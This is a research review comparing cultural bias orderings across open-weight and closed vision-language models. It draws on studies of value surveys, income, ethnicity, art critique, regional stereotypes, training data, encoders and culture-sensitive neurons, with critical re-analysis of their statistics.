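Howard and colleagues highlight three ways several models differ from the surveys. Only one, the negative correlation with the WVS on income and Authority, appears in all six models. They interpret it as a sign that models associate Authority with richer homes, although poorer people endorse it more.

The averages behind this result are less dramatic. The survey scores in the table are negative because of how the researchers coded the questions, and a score closer to zero means stronger endorsement.

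| Income level | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 | LLaVA | Molmo | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.65 |
| Middle | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.68 |
| High | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.65 |

Four of these five models attribute the least Authority to people in low-income homes. Molmo doesn't, even though its correlation with the survey is also negative.

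The survey scores barely vary with income. Low- and high-income respondents differ by less than 0.01, and the middle group is only 0.03 lower, whereas China and Germany are 0.90 apart on the same scale. Because ρ depends only on the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps, these small differences can change its sign. A model that attributed more Authority at each step up in income would score −0.5 against this survey, but +0.5 if the order of the low- and high-income groups were reversed. Most of the models fairly clearly associate Authority with better-off homes, but it is much less clear that people show the opposite pattern.

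ρ also does not measure how strong the association is in a model. Qwen2.5-VL's Authority share doubles between low and middle income, but its ρ of −0.50 is closer to zero than the −0.83 for LLaVA, whose share moves by about one percentage point.

LLaVA and Molmo are also the two models whose apparent sensitivity to culture was almost all sampling noise. Howard and colleagues measured sensitivity by how little two lists of values overlap. After they subtracted the noise, sensitivity was 0.55 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.26 for Gemma 3, 0.14 for Qwen3.6, 0.07 for InternVL3 and 0.01 each for LLaVA and Molmo. Qwen2.5-VL's figure is high partly because they ran it with almost no randomness, which made its repeated answers nearly identical, while the other models ran at ordinary levels of randomness.

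LLaVA's ordering could be meaningful despite the noise. Each income level has about 22,000 LLaVA answers, so its average has a standard error of about 0.002 at most. Even a difference of one percentage point could therefore be real, but a user would be unlikely to notice a bias that small in individual answers.

Howard and colleagues ran several checks on the pattern:

| Change to the experiment | Models with a negative ρ |
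|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 |
| Labels from three judge models instead of one | 6 of 6 |
| No mention of the economic context in the question | 6 of 6 |
| The model imagines being the person in the picture | 5 of 6 |
| No picture, with the setting named in words | 3 of 4 |

The pattern also appeared in 33 of 36 combinations of model and depicted race. The sign of the correlation is therefore quite stable, but its size varies. With the original question, LLaVA's ρ was −0.83 on all the images, and −0.67 and −0.17 in two checks that used 500 sets each. All of these checks use the same nearly flat survey ordering, so they can't show that the contrast with real people is robust.

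The test without pictures matters most for explaining why the models agree. All the models see the same images, so an odd set of photographs of rich and poor homes could bias them all in the same direction. Howard and colleagues acknowledge this, and answer that the pattern persists without images. But the average ρ weakened from −0.54 to −0.18 across the four models with usable answers, and Molmo's ρ changed sign, to +0.46. The text-only test was also very small, with 918 answers in total, which works out at 27 per model for income, compared with about 67,000 per model with pictures. Molmo's reversal could easily be chance, and so could the weak negative ρ that remained in Gemma 3 or LLaVA.

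### Two patterns that only some families show

The other two patterns concern people whom the dataset labels as Middle Eastern. Howard and colleagues calculated pairwise agreement with the surveys separately for each depicted race, where 0.5 is the level expected by chance. One comparison covers the three income levels, and the other covers how the United States ranks against four other countries.

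| Model | Income, Middle Eastern | Income, other races | United States, Middle Eastern | United States, other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.56 | 0.59–0.78 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.11 | 0.48–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92–0.97 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.19 | 0.52–0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81–0.94 |
| InternVL3 | 0.33 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.47 | 0.36–0.78 |
| LLaVA | 0.37 | 0.44–0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50–0.78 |
| Molmo | 0.70 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.56 | 0.72–0.86 |

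On income, four of the six models score below chance for Middle Eastern people. The evidence is clear for Qwen3.6 and Gemma 3 and reasonable for InternVL3. LLaVA's 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.56, so its result is compatible with chance.

Howard and colleagues suggest that these models attribute much the same values to Middle Eastern people regardless of income. Gemma 3, for instance, gave the same older woman "tradition" and "resilience" in all three homes. This could explain why the survey's ordering disappears, but not why it reverses. If the setting made no difference, agreement should be near 0.5, but Qwen3.6 and Gemma 3 are far below that.

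Badly edited pictures probably aren't the cause, since the Middle Eastern people had the highest average score for resemblance to their source pictures. The labels are a bigger concern. When Howard and colleagues kept only the values on which all three judge models agreed, the gap between Middle Eastern people and everyone else shrank from 0.45 to 0.02 for Qwen3.6 and from 0.47 to 0.13 for Gemma 3. They note that this restriction keeps only about 21% of the values and may add noise. However, the Authority pattern still appeared in all six models under the same restriction.

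The results also depend on the wording of the question. Without the phrase about economic context, InternVL3 was at or above chance at every income level, while Gemma 3 stayed between 0.11 and 0.33. Gemma 3's failure is therefore the most robust of the four models'.

The pattern for the United States appears in three models and is milder. Qwen3.6's answers still match the survey 81% of the time for Middle Eastern people, which is lower than for other races but far above chance. In the study's wording check, which covered all five countries together, leaving national context out of the question shrank the gap between Middle Eastern people and others from 0.17 to 0.05 for Qwen3.6 and from 0.09 to 0.01 for Gemma 3, and reversed it for Molmo. The pattern may therefore depend on the question's wording as well as on the model.

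### Versions and sizes of one family

The two Qwen models differ about as much as models from separate families. Qwen3.6 shows both Middle Eastern patterns, and Qwen2.5-VL shows neither. Their correlations with the MFQ-2 on nationality are 0.73 and −0.07, almost the full range of the panel. Both show the negative result for Authority and income (−0.83 and −0.50). Qwen3.6 is newer and nearly four times larger, and it ran with more randomness, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of these differences.

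InternVL3 allows a cleaner test because Howard and colleagues ran four sizes of the same version. The Authority result was negative in all four, at −1.00 for the 1-billion-parameter model, −0.67 for 8 billion, −0.50 for 14 billion and −0.67 for 38 billion, with no clear trend by size.

The four InternVL3 sizes also resembled each other more than the six main models did. In each of the four survey comparisons, the range of results across the sizes was a third to a half as wide as the range across the main models. On nationality and the MFQ-2, for example, the four sizes ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and the six models from −0.10 to 0.73. The uncertainty intervals are wide, but the results suggest that a finding is more likely to hold for another size of the same version than for the next version.

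### Models that decline to answer

Gemma 4 differed even more from its predecessor, Gemma 3. It refused 91% of the questions about people in religious settings, 98% for nationality and more than 99% for income. It identified 85% of the religious settings, so a failure to recognise them wasn't the cause. Its few answers were much like those of the other models. It described people in Morocco with words such as hospitality, honour and modesty, and people in poor homes with hard work and frugality. Refusing may well be the right response, since nobody can tell a person's politics from a photograph. But the refusals mean we can't tell from the study whether Gemma 3's biases carried over to Gemma 4.

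Partial refusals can also distort a comparison. InternVL3 refused 65% of the questions about political values. In the religious settings, its refusal rate ranged from 52% for people in a Hindu temple to 72% for people in a church. Its political scores therefore come from a minority of the pictures, and that share varies by setting, which is a reason to publish refusal rates next to the orderings.

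### Similar words in stories

Models may agree more when they only have to produce familiar cultural details. In *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) had five open-weight models write children's stories for 42 nationalities. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, the small SmolVLM2 and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each prompt combined a nationality, one of 35 themes, such as honesty or space, and a picture from the web. Each model wrote ten stories per prompt, for a total of 73,500.

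All five models changed their vocabulary with the nationality, and some details recur across families. The ten most distinctive words include "Priya" in every model's Indian stories and "Nile" in every model's Egyptian stories. Mukherjee and Ghosh report that 78% of the distinctive personal names appear in at least three models.

The paper's published word lists, which give the top ten words for 12 of the nationalities, show much less overlap. Five of the roughly 25 names in the Indian lists appear in three or more models, but only one of the roughly 28 names in the Nigerian lists does, Aisha. Omar, one of the paper's examples of a widely shared name, appears only in the lists for the two Gemma models. The 78% figure may come from longer lists, but the published lists don't support it.

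The paper also reports a Jaccard similarity of about 0.86 as evidence of consistency. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either. A value of 0.86 is far too high to describe the overlap between models' distinctive words, because Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3 share three of the 17 words in their combined Indian lists, a similarity of 0.18. The figure appears to be an average that each model reached separately, and two models can have the same average without using the same words.

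Mukherjee and Ghosh also tested whether each model wrote more similar stories for countries with more similar values, as measured by the psychologist Geert Hofstede's national culture survey scores. The typical Kendall's τ was about −0.08 to −0.10 for the Gemma models, near zero for InternVL3 and +0.02 for Qwen2.5-VL. The signs differ between families, but the correlations are all so weak that the models are similar mainly in how little their stories follow the scores. The prompts also named the nationality, so a model could produce "Priya" or "Nile" without using the picture.

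## Do closed and open-weight models order cultures alike?

No study appears to directly correlate the cultural bias scores of closed and open-weight vision-language models. Howard and colleagues tested only open-weight models. Three other studies tested both kinds, but one ranks image features instead of cultures, and the other two compare individual models on only two cultures. Indirect evidence suggests that closed and open-weight models are often biased in the same direction. It doesn't show that they disagree because of whether their weights are open.

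These results may also not hold for current models. Every closed model on these three panels, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, has been replaced by a newer version, and Qwen3-VL, the main open-weight model, has successors too. Howard and colleagues found that two versions of Qwen differed about as much as separate families did.

### How repeated choices reveal a model's associations

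Cherep and colleagues come closest to the comparison we need, because they correlated the rankings of three closed models and one open-weight model. In their experiment, a model repeatedly picks whichever of two generated faces better matches a word such as "trustworthy", and the winner goes into the next round. Ten sliders from 0 to 1 control features such as smiling, eyeglasses and skin colour, and each round the program gives one slider a new random value.

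Suppose a model picks face A over face B three times out of four. Whenever the program offers a switch, the model moves from B to A three times as often as from A to B, so over many rounds it spends three times as long on A. The time spent on each face therefore reflects how strongly the model prefers it. In general, if a model gives face z a hidden score ℓ(z), the method assumes that it picks z′ over z with probability

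P(z′ over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)))

The model then visits each face with a frequency proportional to e^ℓ(z). Each slider's result is the median of the settings visited, excluding the early rounds. A result above 0.5 means the model associates the feature with the word.

Cherep and colleagues ran this ten times for each of 23 words in four domains: faces, paintings, edited photographs, and the physical properties of objects. As a check, they had Qwen3-VL choose between plain colours for words such as "lemon" and "lavender", and it settled on the right part of the colour range each time.

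### Do closed models agree more with each other?

Across the six possible pairs of the four models, rank correlations were highest for edited photographs (0.42 to 0.69), lower for faces and objects (0.30 to 0.56), and lowest for paintings (0.07 to 0.30). Claude and Qwen were the least similar pair on faces. The least similar pair on paintings was Claude and Gemini, whose rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07) even though both models are closed.

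The table below uses the published slider values for a fuller comparison. It ranks nine of the ten face sliders separately for seven of the eight face words, correlates the models' rankings, and averages the correlations.

| Pair of models | Access | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Both closed | 0.60 |
| GPT and Gemini | Both closed | 0.58 |
| Claude and GPT | Both closed | 0.53 |
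| GPT and Qwen | Closed and open-weight | 0.49 |
| Gemini and Qwen | Closed and open-weight | 0.45 |
| Claude and Qwen | Closed and open-weight | 0.37 |

The correlation averages 0.57 between two closed models and 0.44 between a closed and an open-weight model. This gap is small compared with how much each pair's correlation varies from word to word. Claude and GPT correlate at 0.89 for "trustworthy" and 0.10 for "criminal", while GPT and Qwen correlate at −0.02 and 0.55 for the same two words. Eyeglasses explain part of the difference on "trustworthy". They made a face less trustworthy to Claude (0.28) and GPT (0.34) but more trustworthy to Gemini (0.65) and Qwen (0.56), so the effect doesn't divide closed models from open-weight ones.

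Qwen is the only open-weight model of the four and also the only Chinese one, so we can't tell whether a lower correlation comes from openness or from something particular to Qwen. Noise may also contribute, since Qwen's ten runs agreed with each other less than Claude's or GPT's did. But Gemini's runs were about as inconsistent as Qwen's, and Gemini still correlates well with the other two closed models.

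### The "East Asian" slider

Most of the face sliders are unrelated to culture. All four models strongly associate eyeglasses with "intelligent" (0.74 to 0.85) and smiling with "fun" (0.82 to 0.87), and shared associations like these raise the correlations. Only two of the ten sliders, "East Asian" and "Dark/Brown Skin", clearly describe ethnicity, which is only a loose proxy for culture.

On the "East Asian" slider, the four models share a direction for some words and not for others:

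| Word | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Trustworthy | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Hardworking | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Youthful | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Fun | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Criminal | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

All four models score below 0.5 on the first three words and on "intelligent". If each model's direction were a coin toss, all four would agree on a given word one time in eight, so agreement on one word could easily be chance. Agreement on four of the eight words is harder to attribute to chance. But the size of the association varies a lot between models. Gemini's score for "attractive" is much further from 0.5 than Claude's.

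Where the models disagree, Qwen doesn't stand apart. It sides with Gemini on "fun" and with Claude on "criminal".

The closest this study comes to ordering cultures is a comparison of its two ethnicity sliders. For "attractive", "trustworthy" and "hardworking", all four models have a higher value for darker skin than for "East Asian". This ordering has only two entries, and moving one slider may alter a face more than moving the other by the same amount.

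The slider's label is uncertain too. Cherep and colleagues named the sliders automatically, by matching pictures to a list of descriptions. The best matches for this slider included "bloodshot eyes" and "freckled skin" as well as "East Asian ethnicity". If the slider also reddens the eyes, models might judge the faces less attractive for that reason. Because all four models judged faces from the same generator, such a flaw would bias them all in the same direction. Cherep and colleagues therefore describe the results as properties of the models and the generator together.

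### Six judges and two groups of raters

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of everyday scenes. Its benchmark, VOIR DIRE, has 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings, half American and half Chinese. Each image has a question of taste, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Five American and five Chinese raters answered the same questions, and the two groups often disagreed. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in China.

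The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from American developers, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Lee and colleagues measured how far each judge's ratings were from the average rating of each group of raters. A judge tilts towards the Chinese raters if its ratings are closer to their average.

| Images | Average distance from American raters | Average distance from Chinese raters |
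|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On Chinese images, all six judges tilted towards the Chinese raters, and the developer's country mattered little. American models tilted about 0.10 points less than Chinese models did, while the two human groups were 1.77 points apart on average. The effect of country was not statistically significant when Lee and colleagues measured agreement by correlation instead of distance.

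Llama 4 Scout is both American and open-weight, so a model's country can't serve as a proxy for access. The judges' results don't divide neatly by access either. Lee and colleagues tried ten prompts, some of which told the judge to answer as an American, and recorded the smallest gap each judge reached with the American raters on Chinese images. Two closed American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had the smallest and largest gaps, at 1.26 and 1.71 points, and Llama fell between them at 1.35.

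The image being rated explained 57% of the variation in tilt, while the choice of model, the prompt and the developer's country added little. Much of this apparently strong agreement between the judges follows from how Lee and colleagues calculated the tilt. Suppose the American raters give an image 2 and the Chinese raters give it 4. A judge that gives it 4 tilts towards the Chinese raters by 2 points, and one that gives it 3.5 tilts the same way by 1 point. Any two judges that tend to give fairly high scores will therefore tilt the same way on this image, regardless of any bias about Chinese food.

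The judges were generous, giving a 1 or a 2 in only 6 to 16% of their ratings, while the American raters gave many Chinese images low marks. Lee and colleagues argue that generosity isn't the whole explanation, because most judges still leaned towards the Chinese raters when told to answer as Americans. Showing the judges examples of American ratings moved them slightly further from the American raters.

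On average, the six judges slightly favoured American images, rating them 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones. American raters preferred the American images by 2.20 points, and Chinese raters preferred the Chinese images by 0.85. The judges' ratings are nonetheless closer to those of the Chinese raters. Two studies could therefore report opposite biases for the same models if one compared average ratings and the other measured distance from human raters.

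### Fifteen art critics

*Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger panel of fifteen closed and open-weight models. The models wrote critiques of 294 artworks from six traditions: Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each critique with one by a human expert and scored it from 1 to 5.

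Critiques of Western art scored 0.39 points higher on average than critiques of Chinese art, and 13 of the 15 models showed a gap in this direction. Both extremes were OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.08 points higher on Western art, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.07 points higher on Chinese art.

At least three of the models are open-weight (Qwen3-VL-235B, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-VL2). One of the two exceptions to the Western advantage is the closed GPT-5.2, so at least two of these three must show the advantage, as most of the closed models do.

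With two cultures, however, there are only two possible orders, so any two models either agree completely (ρ = 1) or disagree completely (ρ = −1). When 15 models split 13 to 2, 79 of the 105 pairs agree, and the average ρ is 0.50, a moderate correlation despite the large majority.

Yu and colleagues had scores for six traditions, enough to compare how models order more than two of them. They published an average for each tradition and each model's gap between Chinese and Western art, but not each model's score for every tradition. Those scores could show whether closed and open-weight models also rank, say, Korean and Islamic art in the same order.

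Using one judge for every critique is the study's main weakness. If Claude Opus 4.5 scores critiques of Chinese art more harshly, all 15 models will appear to share a bias that is actually the judge's. To test this, Yu and colleagues removed the culture label from 50 critiques by GPT-4o. The gap grew from 0.54 to 0.61 points, and they concluded that the judge wasn't biased. But the judge could still infer the culture from a critique that discusses ink technique and a Ming-dynasty painter. A second judge would have been a better check, but the judges they tried disagreed badly about how to score.

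The gap was still 0.40 points when Yu and colleagues compared only landscapes, so it doesn't seem to come from differences in subject matter. It may partly reflect how hard the works are to interpret, or how easily a model can match the expert's critique.

### Thirty-four regions, without images

Text-only tests give a much clearer picture of agreement. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, asked six models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) about people from China's 34 provincial-level regions. The study correlates full orderings between models, though regions within a country are not the same as cultures and the tests used no pictures.

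In one part, the models rated people from each region on four traits related to warmth, such as friendliness, and four related to competence, such as intelligence. In the other, they chose between two people who differed only in where they came from, for example to decide which of two equally qualified students should get a place on an exchange programme. The models compared every pair of regions in both orders, and a region's score was the share of its comparisons in which the person from that region was chosen.

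| What the models judged | Average ρ between models |
|---|---|
| Competence | 0.88 |
| Work decisions | 0.85 |
| Warmth | 0.76 |
| Social decisions | 0.74 |
| Education decisions | 0.60 |

With 34 regions, a correlation of about 0.34 is statistically significant, so most of these orderings are more similar than chance would explain. The models share some recognisable stereotypes. GLM-5.2 rated people from Shanghai 5.0 out of 5 for capability and 2.1 for friendliness, and GPT-5.4 rated them 4.6 and 2.8. Both rated people from Sichuan the friendliest.

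Di and colleagues don't group the models by access. GPT, Claude and Gemini are all closed, but they don't form a separate cluster. On warmth, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 have the lowest correlation of the 15 pairs, at 0.59. GLM-5.2 correlates at 0.81 or more with every other model.

Education is the exception, with GLM-5.2's correlations with the other five models ranging from −0.02 to 0.40, while those five correlate with each other at 0.75 to 0.97. The five tended to choose students from higher-income regions, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 between a region's score and its income. For GLM-5.2 that correlation was 0.02, though it still chose students from some regions far more often than others.

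GLM-5.2 orders cultures almost the same way as the other models when rating competence (correlations of 0.89 to 0.94), but differently when choosing who gets an educational opportunity. A very high correlation on one task doesn't guarantee that two models will agree on a related one, so a claim that closed and open-weight models order cultures alike would have to specify the task.

### Less biased does not mean differently ordered

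Two earlier benchmarks of vision-language models, VLBiasBench from 2024 and REVAL from 2025, found less bias in closed models than in open-weight ones. These findings concern the level of bias, meaning how large a model's bias is overall, and not which groups it favours, so they don't show whether a bias found in an open-weight model carries over to a closed one. The smaller regional drop for closed models in GIMMICK, the heritage benchmark, is also a difference in level.

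Di and colleagues found that two models can differ in their level of bias and still order regions similarly. They measured the level of bias by how widely a model's ratings varied between regions. On the warmth and competence traits, the average standard deviation was 0.66 for GLM-5.2 and 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 5, so GLM-5.2 is about one and a half times as biased by this measure. Yet the two models' orderings correlate at 0.81 for warmth and 0.92 for competence.

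Other text-only studies also find differences in the level of bias that could be mistaken for differences in how models order cultures. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares where models place countries on a map of cultural values with the countries' actual positions. On the map's first dimension, Qwen's bias was 0.10 to 0.13 higher than that of Claude, Gemini and GPT, which did not differ detectably from one another. The gap could equally reflect a difference between closed and open-weight models or between American and Chinese developers. Because the bias is averaged for each model, the result can't show whether Qwen misplaces the same countries as the others.

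Closed models don't all have the same level of bias either. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested how far models lean towards individualism and found almost identical levels of bias in Claude and GPT-5.4, and a lower level in Gemini. Claude and GPT-5.4 may still rank cultures differently, because two models can have the same average bias but differ in which groups it affects.

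A model's level of bias can even depend on the task. When Di and colleagues asked for ratings, Claude Sonnet 5 varied least between regions, but it was one of the two models that varied most when choosing between people. GLM-5.2 varied most in the ratings and least in the choices. Someone who picked Claude for its even ratings and then used it to select students would therefore be using one of the most biased models on the panel.

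## Why would some orderings be shared and others not?

Developers train vision-language models on similar pictures from the web and often reuse parts of each other's models, which should make the orderings of different families more alike. But each developer chooses its own languages, later training and refusals, and these choices should make the orderings differ. Only the effect of languages on cultural bias has been tested in a controlled experiment, and the evidence on the other factors is indirect or missing.

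| Component | Likely effect on orderings | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web pictures and captions | More alike | Correlations, for gender bias |
| Vision encoder | More alike if families share an encoder or its data | Correlations, for race, gender and age bias |
| Language model | More alike if families share one | Comparison of three models, on cultures |
| Languages in the training text | Less alike | Controlled experiment, on two regions |
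| Instruction and preference training | Probably less alike | Conjecture |
| Refusal rules | Less alike on the surface | Refusal rates, which don't reveal the ordering underneath |

### Pictures from the same web

*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used place names in English captions to estimate which countries are shown in three large public datasets' pictures of 20 everyday things, such as houses and flags. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. Twelve of the 15 most common countries were the same in all three datasets, so developers who choose different datasets still get a similar mix of countries.

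The mix of countries in the training data varies with the language of the captions. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%. A family trained on captions in many languages may therefore have a different mix.

More pictures of a place don't guarantee higher accuracy there. In the test by Kadiyala and colleagues, models named the right country more often for South Asia than for Western Europe, although the web data is skewed towards rich countries.

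The best evidence that bias passes from data to models comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures. Girrbach and colleagues used software to find the people in these pictures and label about 200 million of them by perceived gender and ethnicity. People labelled as Middle Eastern were about three times as common in pictures with crime words in the caption as in the dataset overall, and people labelled as Black were about one and a half times as common.

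To test whether models pick up such associations, Girrbach and colleagues calculated how often pictures matching each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "client", showed women rather than men. They then measured how strongly models linked each category with women. One of the models was CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Many vision-language models use its image half as their vision encoder. The proportion of women in the matching pictures predicted 57 to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias between categories, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

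These figures correspond to correlations of around 0.8 between data and model. If two models each correlate at 0.8 with the same data, and everything else that shapes them is unrelated, they should correlate with each other at about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Shared data could therefore produce a fair amount of agreement between families, though many differences could remain.

This calculation is for gender bias, however. Girrbach and colleagues also tried to trace ethnic bias, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared with people who weren't white. They also didn't retrain a model on altered data. Cultural orderings plausibly pass from data to models in the same way, but this remains a conjecture.

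### The vision encoder

The encoder's bias also seems to depend more on its training data than on its design. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models spanning 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. It measured whether each model placed one group closer than another to pleasant words or pictures. The choice of dataset predicted the size of the bias, while architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered for quality tended to show more bias.

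The direction of the bias was more consistent than its size. In 79% of the 3,406 results, the direction matched the associations found in people. That share includes easy cases such as preferring flowers to insects, and the tests of social groups covered only race, gender and age, and only in English. Still, this suggests that encoders trained on different data can be biased in the same direction by different amounts.

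Bias in an encoder can also affect a system's output. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that social biases in the representations of CLIP-type models carried over into the pictures and captions the models retrieved, though the study doesn't fully establish causation.

Models that share an encoder can still have different language models. The LLaVA models in *Beyond Words* (2025) all use a CLIP encoder, but their language models are Vicuna, Yi and Qwen. A result for one LLaVA model may therefore not hold for another.

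Pictures can also change which groups a single model favours. *VIGNETTE* (2025) compared Llama-3.2's choices with and without images. With images, it chose people with British, Scottish, European and Hispanic identities more often, and people with Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani identities less often. The language model was the same both times, so the change must come from the images or the way the model processes them. The comparison can't separate bias in the encoder from the effect of the pictures themselves.

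How much the encoder matters depends on how much a model uses the picture. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) found that keeping the encoder fixed while training LLaVA-NeXT barely changed the model's tendency to rely on text over the image, though this tendency isn't a cultural bias. When a model relies mostly on text, its cultural ordering probably comes from the language model. Reliance on text may vary by topic, since Howard and colleagues found that removing the picture weakened the match with surveys much more for religion than for nationality.

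### The language model and its languages

Ananthram and colleagues tested whether a language model's training languages affect how a vision-language model built on it handles pictures. They built their own models by joining the same CLIP encoder to either Llama2 or Baichuan2, using the same pictures and joining method for both. Each language model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments), but Llama2's training text was mostly English, while Baichuan2's was a balanced mix of English and Chinese.

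The table gives each version's Western-to-East-Asian ratio, where 1 means no gap. "Opposite reactions" refers to artworks that English speakers found positive and Chinese speakers found negative, or the reverse.

| Task | Prompt | With Llama2 | With Baichuan2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, English- and Chinese-speaking countries | Chinese | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Questions, wider regions | Chinese | 1.29 | 1.16 |
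| Emotions about art | Chinese | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Emotions about art | English | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Art with opposite reactions | Chinese | 2.47 | 1.23 |
| Art with opposite reactions | English | 3.45 | 2.71 |

Ananthram and colleagues found that more Chinese text substantially reduced the Western advantage when the prompts were in Chinese. With English prompts, the reductions were smaller and significant only for art. The models' internal states may explain these results. When the Llama2 version wrote Chinese, its intermediate states still corresponded to English words, while the Baichuan2 version's corresponded to words in both languages.

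Ananthram and colleagues also trained versions with half of the picture captions and instructions in Chinese, but this made no consistent difference to question answering. With English prompts, it even raised the Baichuan2 model's Western advantage on art from 1.98 to 3.40.

The experiment is good evidence that the language mix affects the size of a cultural bias, although Llama2 and Baichuan2, both from 2023, come from different developers and may differ in other ways. Every ratio in the table stays above 1, so the direction of the bias doesn't change. The experiment covers only two regions, so it can't show how the language mix would reorder a longer list of cultures. Some reordering seems likely, since extra Chinese text should help more with pictures from China than with pictures from Nigeria.

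A developer's country predicts these effects poorly. In tests by Lee and colleagues, American and Chinese models differed only slightly in which raters they agreed with. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that model size and the language of the answer, Japanese or English, both affected how strongly a model showed the viewing style typical of each culture.

### Neurons that respond to particular cultures

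If cultural knowledge is stored mainly in the language model, families that share a language model should have similar orderings. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for this knowledge in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL come from different developers, but Pangea's language model is Qwen2, the direct predecessor of the one in Qwen2.5-VL.

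The researchers used multiple-choice questions in English about pictures from 25 cultures. They recorded how often each neuron in the language model fired on questions the model had answered correctly. For each culture, they picked up to 1% of the neurons, choosing ones that fired more often for that culture than for any other. They then switched these neurons off and measured the change in accuracy on new questions.

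| Model | Change for the same culture | Average change for other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −5.5 points | −0.6 points |
| Pangea | −4.3 points | −0.7 points |
| LLaVA | −1.4 points | −0.6 points |

In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, some neurons matter much more for one culture than for others. The effect was weak in LLaVA. A different method of selecting neurons lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 4.4 points on the same culture, but by just as much on the others.

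The neurons were also in similar layers in Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL, but in different layers in LLaVA. Their exact location is less certain than this similarity, because Zhao and colleagues describe it as middle to late layers in one passage and early to middle layers in another. They examined only the language model, so the vision encoder may also hold cultural information.

Their accuracy figures allow a more direct test. Spearman's ρ between the models' rankings of the 25 cultures is 0.83 for Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, 0.67 for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.64 for LLaVA and Pangea, with each culture ranked by its average accuracy across the two halves of the questions. The two models with related language models have the most similar rankings, as expected if orderings come partly from the language model. Howard and colleagues found the same in their religious settings for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3,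 which also have related language models. But with three models and 25 cultures, the difference between 0.83 and 0.67 could be chance.

All three correlations are fairly high, probably in part because of the questions. Every model did worst on Japan, with accuracy from 22 to 40%, and second worst on France, where the local language used in the questions was Breton. Japan had the highest accuracy of any country in the test by Kadiyala and colleagues. Models that recognise Japan so easily in ordinary photographs are unlikely to know less about it than about every other culture here, so the Japanese questions were probably harder than the others. Without Japan and France, the three correlations fall to 0.79, 0.58 and 0.53.

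### Later training and the habit of answering

After joining the encoder and the language model, developers train the combined model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. No published experiment appears to vary this training alone and compare cultural orderings. The closest evidence is *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026), which tested 23 open-weight models on social bias.

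The questions in Melange can't be answered from the information given. For example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to identify the secretary. The right answer is always "unknown", and a model's fairness score is the share of questions it answers that way. One version describes the two people in text, and another shows them in a generated picture.

All 23 models were less fair with pictures than with text. The drop averaged 0.291 and ranged from 0.098 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 0.525 for InternVL3.5-38B. Some of it may come from the format, because the answer options named the people in the text version but gave only their positions in the picture version.

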